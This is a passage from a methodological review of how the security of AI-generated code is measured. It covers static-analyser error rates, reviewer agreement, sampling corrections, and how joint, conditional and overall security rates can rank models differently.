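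In RiskyPy, DeepSeek had the smallest share of insecure programs of the three models but the largest share of flagged programs. The published figures imply that the analysers flagged 94% of its insecure programs and 86% of its secure ones, compared with 81% and 71% for Qwen. With DeepSeek as model A, the formula splits its 12.8-point excess of flags over Qwen into three parts: −1.2 points from the true difference, 5.8 from the higher sensitivity on DeepSeek's code, and 8.2 from the higher false-positive rate. If the error rates had been equal, DeepSeek's share of flagged programs would have been about one point lower than Qwen's.

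Some of the 12.5-point gap in security may be due to chance, because the programs come from three runs of only 73 tasks. An LLM judge gave the verdicts, and Lunghi and colleagues compared it with two human annotators. But the reversal remains when programs that failed to work are included. Across all 219 outputs per model, the judge found 45.7% of DeepSeek's and 58.0% of Qwen's insecure, while Semgrep flagged 90.0% of DeepSeek's and 74.9% of Qwen's.

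RiskyPy selected its tasks by analyser warnings on solutions from the stronger of two trial models, which may explain part of the reversal. A capable model that solves the tasks in a similar way will get the same warnings, whether or not its code is exploitable.

### Coding style

A harmless coding habit can determine whether a tool can read the code at all. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written C++ solutions to 851 programming-contest problems with solutions from three AI models. One tool it used, ESBMC, searches mathematically for inputs that would make a program fail. ESBMC failed to parse 89.9% of the human programs but only 22.7% of those from Google's Gemma model. The main cause was a line that loads the whole standard library at once, which appeared in 84.1% of the human programs and none of Gemma's.

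Mahmud and colleagues made three edits that did not change what the programs do, including replacing that line. The share of human programs that ESBMC could not parse fell to 21.5%, while Gemma's stayed at 22.7%. The researchers report results only for programs on which ESBMC reached a verdict. If they had counted every program without a reported fault as secure, human code would have looked safer than Gemma's before the edits, with a flag rate of at most 7% against 17%, and less safe afterwards, at 35% against 17%.

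Two other tools in the same study gave opposite rankings of AI and human code, even without a parsing problem. Sanitisers, which detect memory and arithmetic errors while a program runs, flagged 9.3% of the compiled AI programs and 2.6% of the human ones. The static analyser clang-tidy flagged 28% to 34% of each model's programs and 59% of the human ones, and Mahmud and colleagues could not explain why. Both results may be correct, because the tools look for different faults, but only the sanitiser result supports the claim that AI code is less safe than human code.

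Improta and colleagues identify one such difference in results from Pylint, which checks Python for general quality rather than security. Pylint warns when code uses a part of an object that its author marked as internal by starting the name with an underscore. Experienced programmers often use such parts deliberately. This rule produced 202,259 of the 429,247 findings in human code, but was not among the five most common in DeepSeek-Coder's 319,643. Excluding the rule reverses the comparison, leaving about 227,000 findings in human code and more than 300,000 in DeepSeek-Coder's.

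A similar check on their security results does not change the ranking. Semgrep reported 6.6 times as many findings in DeepSeek-Coder's Java code as in human-written Java code. Sensitive data in log files (CWE-532) and leftover debugging code (CWE-489) make up 62% of DeepSeek-Coder's findings. Whether a logging statement is a vulnerability depends on what it records and who can read the log, which is rarely clear from a single function. Without these two weakness types, DeepSeek-Coder's code still has 4.9 times as many findings, so the debugging information it prints explains only part of the gap.

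### Code length

Longer code gives an analyser more chances to raise a false alarm. If each line of secure code independently has a small probability q of triggering one, the false-positive rate for an output of n lines is

F = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 0.5%, the analyser wrongly flags about 10% of secure 20-line functions and 18% of secure 40-line functions. This matters for human–AI comparisons because the assistants that Improta and colleagues studied wrote functions with roughly half as many lines as people did. But the difference in length depends on the model. When Improta's group later tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 harder tasks, its functions averaged 99% of the human length in Python and 79% in C.

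Mahmud and colleagues found that the analyser Cppcheck flagged AI and human programs at broadly similar rates, but that an increase of one standard deviation in program length multiplied the odds of a flag by about six. After they adjusted for length, the odds of a flag for an AI program were 0.68 times those for a human one, with a 95% interval from 0.57 to 0.81.

Adjusting for length is not always the right correction, because longer code also has more room for real vulnerabilities. A model may also write short functions because it leaves out input checks, and comparing its code only with equally short human code could then hide the difference the study set out to measure. The adjusted figure describes programs of equal length, but a buyer choosing between two assistants needs to know about the programs they actually write.

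### Methods tuned against the analyser that scores them

Error rates are most likely to differ when a method uses an analyser to improve the code and the study uses the same analyser to measure the improvement. The method removes the vulnerabilities that the analyser can detect, so those that remain are disproportionately ones it misses. The analyser's sensitivity is therefore lower on the treated code than on the untreated code.

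Lunghi and colleagues tested four such methods on RiskyPy. Steering runs Semgrep after each line the model writes. If Semgrep raises a warning, Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning to the prompt, and lets the model continue. Comment does much the same but puts the warning in a code comment. FDSP has the model repair the finished program, using Bandit's report in one version and Semgrep's in another. A fifth method, Self-Refine, has the model criticise and revise its own code without an analyser.

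The table gives the percentage-point change for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on two scores: the share of tasks with a working program that neither analyser flags, and the share with a working program that the judge rates as secure.

| Method | Analyser that guides it | Change in unflagged programs | Change in secure programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | None | +16.4 | +11.0 |
| Comment | Semgrep | +12.3 | −6.8 |
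| Steering | Semgrep | +47.0 | +11.9 |
| FDSP | Bandit | +43.8 | +13.7 |
| FDSP | Semgrep | +48.4 | +9.1 |

According to the judge, Steering and Self-Refine helped by almost the same amount, but Steering's gain looks nearly three times as large in the analysers' results. The Semgrep version of FDSP also ranks first in those results, although it helped less than Self-Refine according to the judge.

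The four guided methods, each tested on three models, give 12 comparisons with unguided code. The analyser-based score improved significantly in all 12, by 12.3 to 48.4 points, but the judge-based score did so in only two, the DeepSeek results for Steering and for FDSP with Bandit. The other ten may still have had an effect that was not detected, especially with 73 tasks and an imperfect judge. Small samples do not fully explain the difference, though, because in the eight comparisons with Qwen models, the judge-based score fell six times, stayed the same once and rose once, by half a point.

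Scoring the code with a second analyser would not have fixed the problem here. Bandit guided the first version of FDSP, yet Bandit's and Semgrep's flag rates for Qwen2.5-72B both fell from 74.9% to 8.2%. The two tools share the rules that matter most on this benchmark. To score a method independently, a check must be able to detect vulnerabilities that the guiding analyser cannot, as a security test or an exploit may.

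### Changes in the analyser

Developers keep changing the analysers, which is another source of unequal errors in comparisons over time. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran three CodeQL releases on 20,000 snapshots of open-source C and C++ projects, rather than on generated code. Half of the snapshots were from before a known vulnerability was fixed and half from after a fix. They counted a snapshot as flagged if CodeQL reported any security finding in the files that the fix changed.

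| CodeQL release | Vulnerable snapshots flagged | Fixed snapshots flagged | All snapshots flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.1% | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| 2024 | 13.1% | 13.0% | 13.1% |
| 2026 | 20.7% | 21.3% | 21.0% |

The flag rate nearly tripled on essentially the same code. Someone who used a rate from the 2021 release as the baseline and measured new code with the 2026 release could report a steep decline in security that came entirely from the tool. The newer release's higher flag rate could just as easily hide a real improvement in a model.

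In all three releases, sensitivity and specificity add up to almost exactly 1, so CodeQL was about as likely to flag a fixed snapshot as a vulnerable one. This test is harsher than those in most studies of generated code, because a fix often changes only a few lines, and an unrelated warning elsewhere in the file will appear both before and after it. Some warnings on fixed snapshots may also point to other real vulnerabilities. The results therefore show that the newer releases reported more, but not how accurate CodeQL would be on a benchmark of generated code.

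The differences also don't isolate the effect of upgrading CodeQL, as Tang and colleagues warn. The releases differed in their rules and in how they read the code, since the 2021 setup compiled each project and the later ones did not. But the whole setup matters when comparing published rates, because all of it can change between two papers.

Updating an analyser can raise or lower the share of code it flags. The 2024 release of Infer, Meta's static analyser, flagged 10.2% of vulnerable snapshots and 5.1% of fixed ones, while the 2026 release flagged 8.5% and 8.9%, respectively. A general correction for an analyser's age is therefore impossible, and researchers have to rerun one version on both sets of outputs. Lunghi and colleagues, for example, used a frozen copy of 225 Semgrep rules for every method.

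Freezing the version keeps the tool constant, but its error rates can still change if the code does. Tang and colleagues also compared snapshots from different years while holding the mix of projects fixed. The 2024 CodeQL release had a lower F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on the later code, on average, for every gap from one to nine years. New models may likewise adopt libraries or idioms that older rules do not cover, and a frozen analyser would then report fewer findings even if the code were no safer.

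### Checking the comparison itself

Because of such differences, an overall accuracy figure cannot show that an analyser is fit for a comparison. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) illustrates this outside programming with an automatic scorer that decides whether a chatbot has made unsupported claims about films, cities and scientists that do not exist. The scorer's overall F1 was 0.916, which most researchers would consider good. Yet its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 false alarm in 38 answers) to 33.3% (7 in 21) across six ways of prompting the chatbot, although a formal test did not rule out that the true rates were equal.

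Crayton then checked the comparison directly by having a separate rater label answers from the same models to the same questions under different prompts. For one pair of prompts, the difference was 9.3 points with the automatic scorer but 2.3 with the rater's labels, so the scorer overstated it by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). In two other comparisons, the scorer and the rater agreed on the direction of the difference. An analyser can therefore be good enough for one comparison in a study and misleading in another.

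The same check would work for code. Researchers would label both models' outputs for a random sample of tasks, then compare the difference between the models in labels with the difference in flags. They need an interval for the gap between those two differences, because a small sample can easily miss a distortion. Measuring each model's error rates separately takes more labels. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates would take about 292 negative cases per group. If 60% of outputs are secure, that means labelling nearly 490 outputs per model.

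In principle, each group's rate can be corrected with its own sensitivity and specificity, but the result can be too uncertain to use. With 48 labelled answers per prompt, Crayton's correction reduced a difference of 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The rater's labels for the full set gave a difference of 7.0 points. The rater was a language model and no person checked its labels, so any error it made more often under one prompt than another would distort that difference too.

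## How reliable the reference labels are

Sensitivity and specificity compare an analyser's flags with reference labels, so errors in the labels distort both. If a reviewer overlooks a vulnerability that the analyser correctly reports, the study counts that report as a false alarm. Researchers take labels from human reviewers, tests and exploits, sanitisers and formal checkers, or language models acting as judges, and these sources tend to make different kinds of errors.

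| Source | Labels secure code vulnerable when | Labels vulnerable code secure when |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A strict reviewer counts flaws that nobody could exploit | The reviewer overlooks a flaw or looks for only one weakness |
| Tests and exploits | The test checks for something other than a real attack | Nobody tried the right attack, or it could not reach the program |
| Sanitisers | Rarely | The test inputs never trigger the fault |
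| Formal checkers | The fault needs an input that cannot occur | The search stops before it reaches the fault |
| LLM judges | The model reports flaws that are not there | The model overlooks a flaw |

### Human reviewers and Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually check human labels by having two people label the same outputs independently. The share of outputs on which they agree can look better than it is, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

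κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if each person assigned labels at random but kept their own totals of "secure" and "vulnerable". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Lunghi and colleagues had two software engineers, with eight and seven years of experience, label 50 programs from RiskyPy. One rated 30 secure and the other 17. By chance, both would label 0.60 × 0.34, or 20%, of the programs "secure" and 0.40 × 0.66, or 26%, "not secure", so the expected agreement (p_e) is about 0.47. They agreed on 33 programs, so the observed agreement (p_o) is 0.66 and kappa is 0.36.

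Firouzi and Ghafari report a kappa of 0.94 between two reviewers. One labelled all 1,080 outputs and the other labelled 108 of them, one per task, so the remaining 972 labels rest on one person's judgement. If about 39% of the 108 were vulnerable, as in the full set, a kappa of 0.94 corresponds to about three disagreements. The paper gives the figure after describing how the reviewers settled their disagreements, but it doesn't make clear whether they calculated it before or after settling them.

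Chance does not explain the gap between the two kappas, since with 50 programs the 95% interval for the lower kappa is roughly 0.11 to 0.61. A more likely explanation is that the reviewers were answering different questions. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one named weakness in each output. The two engineers had to decide whether a program contained *any* vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in the context of its task, a judgment that depends on assumptions about who will call the code and with what data.

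The pattern of their disagreements supports this. In 15 of the 17 cases, the same engineer rated the program secure and the other did not. Careless mistakes would have gone in both directions, so the two engineers seem to have had different thresholds for what counts as exploitable. One approved 30 programs and the other 17, which would have limited kappa to 0.51 even if they had ranked all 50 identically from safest to most dangerous.

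The two studies also used different code and different reviewers, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gap comes from the definition. To find out, the same reviewers would have to label the same outputs under both definitions. But disagreement between reviewers clearly affects the measured rate, since one engineer judged 40% of the 50 programs insecure and the other judged 66% insecure.

A narrow definition of security makes agreement easier but excludes more flaws. Under Firouzi and Ghafari's labels, a program that avoids SQL injection but contains a hard-coded password counts as secure if SQL injection was the target. Kappa also measures only consistency, so two reviewers who overlook the same flaw agree perfectly. One easily overlooked flaw is in a generated program that redirects visitors only to addresses that match a pattern for an approved domain. An attacker can get past the check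 by writing the approved name before an @ sign and another domain after it. The static analysers did not flag this code, and GPT-4o often presented it as secure.

### Tests and exploits

A successful exploit is strong evidence that a program is vulnerable, but a failed one is weaker evidence that it is secure, because the attack may have been the wrong one or may never have reached the program. On BaxBench, for example, Lunghi and colleagues found that repairing DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs with FDSP and Bandit reduced the share that attacks could exploit from 32.1% to 0%. However, the repairs had changed the address on which the servers accept connections, so the exploits could not connect, and only 2.4% of the programs still worked.

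Exploits can also show how much vulnerable code the analysers miss. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python programs from three security datasets, and neither tool reported anything in 654 of them. A language model then searched those 654 files and suggested 394 possible vulnerabilities in 235 files. A second agent, built on the same model, wrote attacks for each suggestion and ran them in isolated containers. Pourleyli and colleagues counted a vulnerability as confirmed if at least three of five attempts succeeded. They confirmed 120 vulnerabilities in 83 files, or 12.7% of the 654.

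This figure could be too low, because the agent never attacked the 419 files in which the model had flagged no vulnerabilities. The agent also failed to trigger 208 of the vulnerabilities the model did flag, but Pourleyli and colleagues stress that a failed attack does not prove a false alarm.

The figure could also be too high, because the same model flagged possible vulnerabilities and judged the evidence for them. Repeating the check five times reduces random errors but not mistakes that the model makes every time. The agent confirmed all 29 suspected cases of weak random numbers (CWE-338 and CWE-330), but it often had to show only that the generator was not cryptographic, not that an attacker would gain anything by predicting its output.

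Of the 120 confirmations, 106 came from RedCode, a dataset of deliberately risky code. In SecurityEval, the only one of the three datasets built around code-generation tasks, the agent confirmed 2 of 37 suspected vulnerabilities. The study shows that exploitable code can pass two analysers, but its 12.7% figure does not apply to ordinary generated code.

### Sanitisers and formal checkers

A sanitiser reports errors that occur while a program runs, so its false alarms are rare. It misses errors that the test inputs don't trigger, and it finds nothing in a program that has no tests. In the study by Mahmud and colleagues, sanitisers flagged 9.3% of compiled AI programs, but many of the unflagged programs had no tests. Counting only programs that ran at least one test raises the share from 9.3% to 15.5% for AI programs and from 2.6% to 4.3% for human programs.

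The formal checker ESBMC checks inputs that no test tries, but it can raise false alarms and miss real faults. In one program, it reported an arithmetic overflow that occurs only if the input is the smallest integer the variable can hold, which the contest problem rules out. In another, it reported no fault, although sanitisers had detected an overflowing counter in three of eight tests. The counter overflows after more than two billion iterations of a loop, and ESBMC had checked only the first ten iterations of each loop.

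ESBMC and the sanitisers both reached a verdict on 2,162 programs, and the sanitisers observed an error in 219 of them. According to the published counts, ESBMC flagged 55% of those 219 and 60% of the others, so it flagged programs slightly less often where an error had occurred. Kappa between the two methods is about −0.02, so their agreement is no better than chance.

The two methods can disagree without either being faulty, because a sanitiser detects what went wrong on particular inputs, while ESBMC looks for what could go wrong on any input. But using one as the reference for the other would make the other look worthless. The choice of method also reverses the study's main comparison, between AI and human programs. After adjusting for how many tests each program passed, Mahmud and colleagues found that the odds of a sanitiser error were 2.15 times as high for AI programs as for human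 ones, but the odds of an ESBMC finding were 0.75 times as high.

Formal checking is not always repeatable either. ESBMC stops checking a program after 60 seconds, and how much it checks in that time depends on how busy the computer is. Two runs with the same settings gave different verdicts on 537 programs.

### Language models as judges

Dai and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama judges, which flagged nearly everything in the hand-checked sample, secure or not. In one case, Qwen flagged a leak of sensitive data into a log, although the code did no logging. CodeQL raised no false alarms but caught only 2 of the 21 vulnerable outputs.

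CodeQL and Qwen each matched the human labels on 23 of the 42 outputs, with a kappa of 0.10, but one would make almost any set of programs look secure and the other would make it look dangerous. A study that validates a judge needs to report its sensitivity and specificity, because kappa does not show the direction of the errors.

These error rates are very uncertain because they come from so few outputs. CodeQL's sensitivity, estimated at 2 of 21, has a 95% interval of about 3% to 29%. With the sample estimate, the Rogan-Gladen correction turned a flag rate of 1% on the SafeCoder outputs into a vulnerability rate of 13%. With a sensitivity of 29%, the corrected rate would be 4%, and with a sensitivity of 3%, it would be 46%.

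Even that range is too narrow, because it is correct only if CodeQL never raises a false alarm. CodeQL passed all 21 secure outputs, but that result is compatible with a specificity as low as about 85%, or a false-positive rate of about 15%. A false-positive rate of 1.2% would account for every flag, so the corrected rate could be zero.

The human labels are more informative on their own. If Dai and colleagues sampled at random, as they state, the 21 vulnerable outputs out of 42 give an estimated vulnerability rate of 50% for that model and benchmark, with an interval of 36% to 64%. But the even split might mean that they chose equal numbers of vulnerable and non-vulnerable outputs, in which case the 50% does not estimate the rate.

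Lunghi and colleagues validated their judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on the 50 programs that the two engineers had labelled. Its labels matched one engineer's on 74% of them and the other's on 72%, more often than the engineers agreed with each other (66%). Where the engineers agreed, the judge gave the same label in 28 of 33 cases. On the 17 programs where the engineers disagreed, its label matched one engineer's nine times and the other's eight times.

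The judge's overall insecure rate was close to the lenient engineer's, so the judge was less of a compromise between the two engineers than it appears. The published kappas imply that it rated 21 of the 50 programs (42%) insecure, compared with the engineers' 40% and 66%. Its error rates can be calculated from the same figures.

| Whose labels count as the truth | Share insecure | Judge's sensitivity | Judge's specificity |
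|---|---|---|---|
| The lenient engineer's | 40% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| The strict engineer's | 66% | 0.61 | 0.94 |

By either standard, this judge missed at least three in ten insecure programs. The judges that Dai and colleagues tested missed almost none, but they wrongly flagged most of the secure code. LLM judges therefore don't all err in the same direction, so researchers need to check each combination of model, instructions and tasks separately.

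### Labelling only the flagged code

Reviewing code by hand is slow, so researchers often label only what the analyser flagged, as Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) did in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*. Their expert found a precision of 82% for CodeQL and 74% for Semgrep, which they take as a sign that their metrics are conservative.

An audit that checks only flagged outputs cannot show how many vulnerabilities the tools missed. Suppose that an analyser flags 200 of 1,000 outputs and an audit finds that 164 of the flags (82%) are correct. The audit would give this result however many of the other 800 outputs are vulnerable. If none are, the vulnerability rate is 16.4% and the analyser's sensitivity is 100%. If 500 are, the rate is 66.4% and the sensitivity is about 25%.

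Pourleyli and colleagues, by contrast, attacked only files that the analysers had passed. Their study therefore doesn't show how many of the 701 flagged files were exploitable, and it can't be used to calculate the analysers' sensitivity either.

Many researchers also remove the false positives from the results. The remaining rate is Se × p, which is too low whenever the analyser misses anything. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, removing Semgrep's false positives would leave a rate of 21%, much further from the true 39% than the original rate.

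But the same clean-up can improve a comparison between models. If the analyser is equally sensitive to both models' vulnerabilities, Se cancels when we divide one cleaned rate by the other. In the earlier example of two models with true rates of 40% and 20%, Semgrep's cleaned rates would be about 22% and 11%. Both are far too low, but their ratio is still the correct 2 to 1. Checking whether the sensitivities are equal also requires labels for unflagged code.

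Some researchers do label unflagged code, but they choose what proportion of the sample it makes up. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, inspected 40 outputs, half of which CodeQL had flagged. They found vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 flagged outputs and 2 of the 20 unflagged ones. CodeQL therefore caught 19 of the 21 vulnerable outputs, which the paper reports as a recall of 90.5%.

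That would be CodeQL's sensitivity in the full study only if it flagged half of all outputs. For the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B model at the least random setting, CodeQL flagged about 31%. In 100 such outputs, one would expect about 30 of the 31 flagged (95%) and 7 of the 69 unflagged (10%) to be vulnerable, which gives a sensitivity of 30/37, or 81%.

For a Qwen model after security training, CodeQL flagged only 15% of outputs, and the same calculation gives a sensitivity of 62%. Because the 10% comes from only 2 of 20 outputs, the sensitivity for this model could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 85%. These figures also assume that flagged code from every model is as likely to be vulnerable as the flagged code in the inspected sample, and that the same holds for unflagged code.

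CodeQL still did much better here than in Dai and colleagues' sample. One possible reason is that 12 of the 41 rules that Sun and colleagues used were specific to the benchmark's scenarios.

### Labelling a random subset of everything

A study can avoid these problems by running the analyser on all of a model's outputs and labelling a random subset of them, whether or not the analyser flagged them. Statisticians call this *two-phase sampling*. For each labelled output, let y be 1 if the label is "vulnerable" and 0 if not, and let f be 1 if the analyser flagged it and 0 if not. Then

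estimated rate = flag rate of all outputs + mean of (y − f) in the subset.

A missed vulnerability adds 1 to the sum behind that mean, a false alarm subtracts 1, and a correct verdict adds 0. The mean therefore estimates how far the flag rate is from the true vulnerability rate, whatever the analyser's error rates are. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, this method does not divide by Youden's J, so a weak analyser cannot produce an extreme estimate.

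Let N be the number of outputs, n the number labelled, s² the variance of (y − f) in the subset, and p the estimated rate. If the outputs are independent, the standard error is

SE = √( (1 − n/N) × s²/n + p(1 − p)/N ).

The first term comes from labelling only some of the outputs, and the second from having only N outputs from the model.

Suppose a model writes 2,000 programs and an analyser flags 30% of them. Reviewers label a random 200 and find that the analyser missed 16 vulnerabilities and raised 4 false alarms. The mean of (y − f) is (16 − 4)/200, or 6 percentage points, so the estimated vulnerability rate is 36%. With s² at about 0.096, the standard error is 2.3 points. Using only the 200 labels would give a standard error of 3.4 points, and reviewers would need about 420 labels to match the combined method without the analyser.

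The analyser in this example is wrong about one program in ten, but CodeQL was wrong about nearly one in three in Firouzi and Ghafari's data. With an error rate that high, the combined estimate from 200 labels would have a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with 3.4 from the labels alone. Adding the flags helps only if the variance of (y − f) is smaller than the variance of y, which is p(1 − p).

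A safer variant calculates the share of vulnerable programs separately among the labelled outputs that the analyser flagged and those it did not, then weights each share by how common that group is among all outputs. For CodeQL, this would give a standard error of 3.3 points. Using the analyser this way would not make the estimate worse, but it would add almost nothing to what the reviewers had already found.

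Researchers who compare models need a random subset of each model's code, because the analyser's errors may differ between models. Reviewers should label the code without seeing the analyser's flags or knowing which model wrote it, since either could influence their verdicts.

Random sampling does not correct the labels. If the two engineers in Lunghi and colleagues' study had each labelled the same random subset, their estimates could have been as far apart as their actual figures of 40% and 66%. A larger subset would only make each estimate more precise. Researchers can narrow the gap between reviewers by agreeing on a written definition of "vulnerable" before labelling starts. If two reviewers still disagree, researchers can report the rate under each one's labels to show how much the result depends on the reviewer. Readers cannot learn this from kappa alone.

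## Code that does not work, and what to divide by

Even a perfectly accurate security check can give a misleading score, because it counts a program that does nothing as secure. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker et al., 2024) gives an example from a model trained with SVEN. The task was to write a web page that runs the system's "ping" command on an address the visitor supplies, which creates a risk of command injection. The model's code included a few comments about the command but never ran it, so it counted as secure.

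A method can therefore raise its score by deleting code. When Lunghi and colleagues applied PromSec to Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on RiskyPy, the share of programs that the LLM judge rated secure rose from 47.9% to 68.5%. The judge may have rated every program correctly, but the share that worked fell from 72.6% to 1.4%, which is one program out of 73.

Early studies removed some broken code before scoring. The SVEN security rate, for instance, excludes programs that do not compile and then removes duplicates. But code that compiles may still not do its job, and removing duplicates can distort the rate. If a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once, the rate is 50%, although only one output in ten is secure. Fu and colleagues compared this rate with the share of outputs that were both secure and correct. For the CodeGen model trained with SVEN, the security rate was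 71.9%, but only 29.1% of outputs were both secure and correct. SVEN's advantage over the untrained model was 18.3 points on the first measure and 3.1 on the second.

### Three rates

Suppose that two models each write one program for the same 100 tasks, and that we know which programs work and which are secure.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Working and secure | 32 | 56 |
| Working and vulnerable | 8 | 24 |
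| Broken and secure | 54 | 14 |
| Broken and vulnerable | 6 | 6 |
| **Secure among all outputs** | 86% | 70% |
| **Secure among working outputs** | 80% | 70% |
| **Working and secure among all tasks** | 32% | 56% |

The *overall security rate* is the share of all outputs that are secure, whether or not the code works. For Model A, it is 86%.

The *conditional rate* counts only working outputs, so Model A's is 32 out of 40, or 80%. It suits a developer who tests every program, discards the failures, and wants to know how likely each remaining program is to be secure.

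The *joint rate* is the share of all tasks for which the output both works and is secure. It suits someone who wants to know how often a request will produce code that is safe to use. Model A has better overall and conditional rates, but Model B has the higher joint rate because it solves twice as many tasks.

The joint and conditional rates are related by

joint rate = share of outputs that work × conditional rate.

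*BaxBench* (2025) reports that even the best model got only 60% of programs right, and that attacks succeeded on average against more than half of each model's correct programs. If a model gets 60% of programs right and half of those are secure, then 30% of all its programs are both correct and secure.

Replacing Model A's eight working but vulnerable programs with empty files would raise its overall rate to 94% and its conditional rate to 100%, but its joint rate would stay at 32%. The joint rate is therefore much harder to inflate, but it counts a broken program and a vulnerable one as equally bad. Developers will usually notice that a program doesn't work, but they can ship a vulnerability without noticing it. Model B would give its users 24 working but vulnerable programs and Model A only eight, so a cautious buyer might still prefer Model A.

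Publishing all four counts lets readers calculate whichever rate they need. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) published them in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, where they showed models the tests their programs had failed and let them revise the code. Of 465 programs, 80 became both working and secure, and none that had been both got worse. Eight programs stopped working after the revision, but the joint rate alone would have hidden this because all eight were vulnerable to begin with and so counted as failures both times.

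### One name, different rates

Papers use similar names for different rates. Fu and colleagues call the joint rate secure-pass@1. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024), which presents the CodeSecEval benchmark, uses "Secure-Pass@1" for the overall rate, the share of programs that pass the security tests "regardless of functional correctness". It calls the joint rate "Pass@1".

The conditional rate also has two versions. Fu and colleagues calculate it for each task and average over tasks, scoring a task 0 if none of its outputs work. *SEEK* (2026) does the same with five outputs per task. With one output per task, this average equals the joint rate, so Model A would score 32% instead of 80%. With several outputs per task, every task with no working output still lowers the average, so it partly measures how many tasks the model can solve.

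The number after the @ sign matters too. If a model writes n programs for a task and s of them are working and secure, then

secure-pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. This is the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen programs is both working and secure. With 3 good programs out of 10, secure-pass@1 is 30% and secure-pass@5 is 92%. But a developer with five programs still has to find the secure one, and ordinary tests only show which of them work.

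Papers still differ in their main measure. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) uses the joint rate and also reports the other two. *CAT-RAG* (2026) uses the overall security rate and reports joint results as a further check.

### A warning that stopped servers from starting properly

BaxBench requires each server to accept connections from any address, and Semgrep flags this setting. When Lunghi and colleagues passed these warnings to the models through Steering, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases where the original program had worked, although the prompt instructed them to put the task first.

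As after FDSP's repairs, attacks typically could not reach the changed servers. The table compares the two methods on DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

| | No guidance | Steering | FDSP (Bandit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 65.9% | 48.0% | 2.4% |
| Not successfully attacked, among all outputs | 67.9% | 77.8% | 100% |
| Secure among working outputs | 59% | 60% | 100% |
| Working and secure among all tasks | 38.9% | 28.6% | 2.4% |

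Steering hardly changed the servers' conditional rate and lowered their joint rate by ten points, although it appears to make them safer if we count successful attacks. FDSP's overall and conditional rates are both perfect, but the conditional rate is based on about six working programs out of 252. Only the share of working programs and the joint rate show that FDSP broke nearly every program.

### PromSec and partial credit

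Dai and colleagues found a similar conflict with static analysers when they applied PromSec to GPT-3.5 on the 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks. They again counted a program as secure only if it passed all three of their analysers.

| | GPT-3.5 alone | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by Bearer | 64.5% | 73.3% |
| Passed by Bandit | 75.4% | 84.7% |
| Working | 50.8% | 31.7% |
| Secure among working outputs | 63% | 77% |
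| Working and secure (Secure-Pass@1) | 32.2% | 24.5% |

The number of tasks with a program that was both working and secure fell from 367 to 279. The published percentages imply that 115 of the original 367 programs stopped working but stayed free of warnings, and another 6 still worked but gained a warning. PromSec therefore lost at least 121 such programs and produced at least 33 new ones.

Dai and colleagues also looked at why such programs fail. They inspected 183 cases in which the output of a different model, DeepSeek-Coder, went from working but insecure to "secure" but broken under one of four methods. In 143 of them (78%), the method had removed the vulnerable code. PromSec did this in 58 of its 63 cases. One output from CodeGuard+ kept only the import lines and the function's header. Eight of the 183 programs contained vulnerabilities that all three analysers had missed.

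The joint rate gives no credit to a program that fails one test out of ten, though a developer might fix it in a minute. Dai and colleagues therefore proposed a score called SAFE, which gives partial credit. For one output per task, it is the average over tasks of

secure × (e^c − 1) / (e − 1),

where "secure" is 1 or 0 and c is the share of functional tests that the program passes. A secure program scores 1 if it passes every test, 0.85 if it passes 90% of them, and 0.38 if it passes half.

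The choice of curve is arbitrary. Suppose that one method solves 40% of tasks completely and securely and produces nothing for the rest, while another writes a secure program for every task, but each program passes only half its tests. SAFE gives the first method 0.40 and the second 0.38. If credit were proportional to the tests passed, the scores would be 0.40 and 0.50, and the ranking would reverse. No data on how long developers take to finish partly working programs supports either curve. Liang and colleagues say they did not measure this effort, and they use SAFE only to check how much their results depend on the strict joint rule.

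For PromSec on GPT-3.5, SAFE fell from 0.445 to 0.381, a drop of 14% (the paper's text gives 28%). This drop agrees with the joint rate. But for PromSec with GPT-4o on SecCodePLT+, SAFE rose from 0.107 to 0.123 while the joint rate fell from 4.0% to 3.5%. The fall in the joint rate is only about six of 1,201 tasks, so it may be chance. Still, reporting only SAFE would make PromSec look like an improvement there.

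### Requiring every check to agree

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) used a stricter joint rule on CodeSecEval. A program had to satisfy CodeQL, Bandit and a GPT-4o judge, and also pass the benchmark's tests, which check both function and security. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed each check before the researchers changed the prompts.

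| Method | CodeQL | Bandit | GPT-4o judge | Tests | All must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3 | 61.2 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| SafeCoder | 64.8 | 54.6 | 10.1 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| PromSec | 98.5 | 80.7 | 20.6 | 13.3 | 15.5 |

Tessa and colleagues report that SVEN fell from 66.3% to 7.0% and SafeCoder from 54.6% to 10.2%. In the text, they attribute both starting figures to CodeQL, but SafeCoder's 54.6% comes from Bandit.

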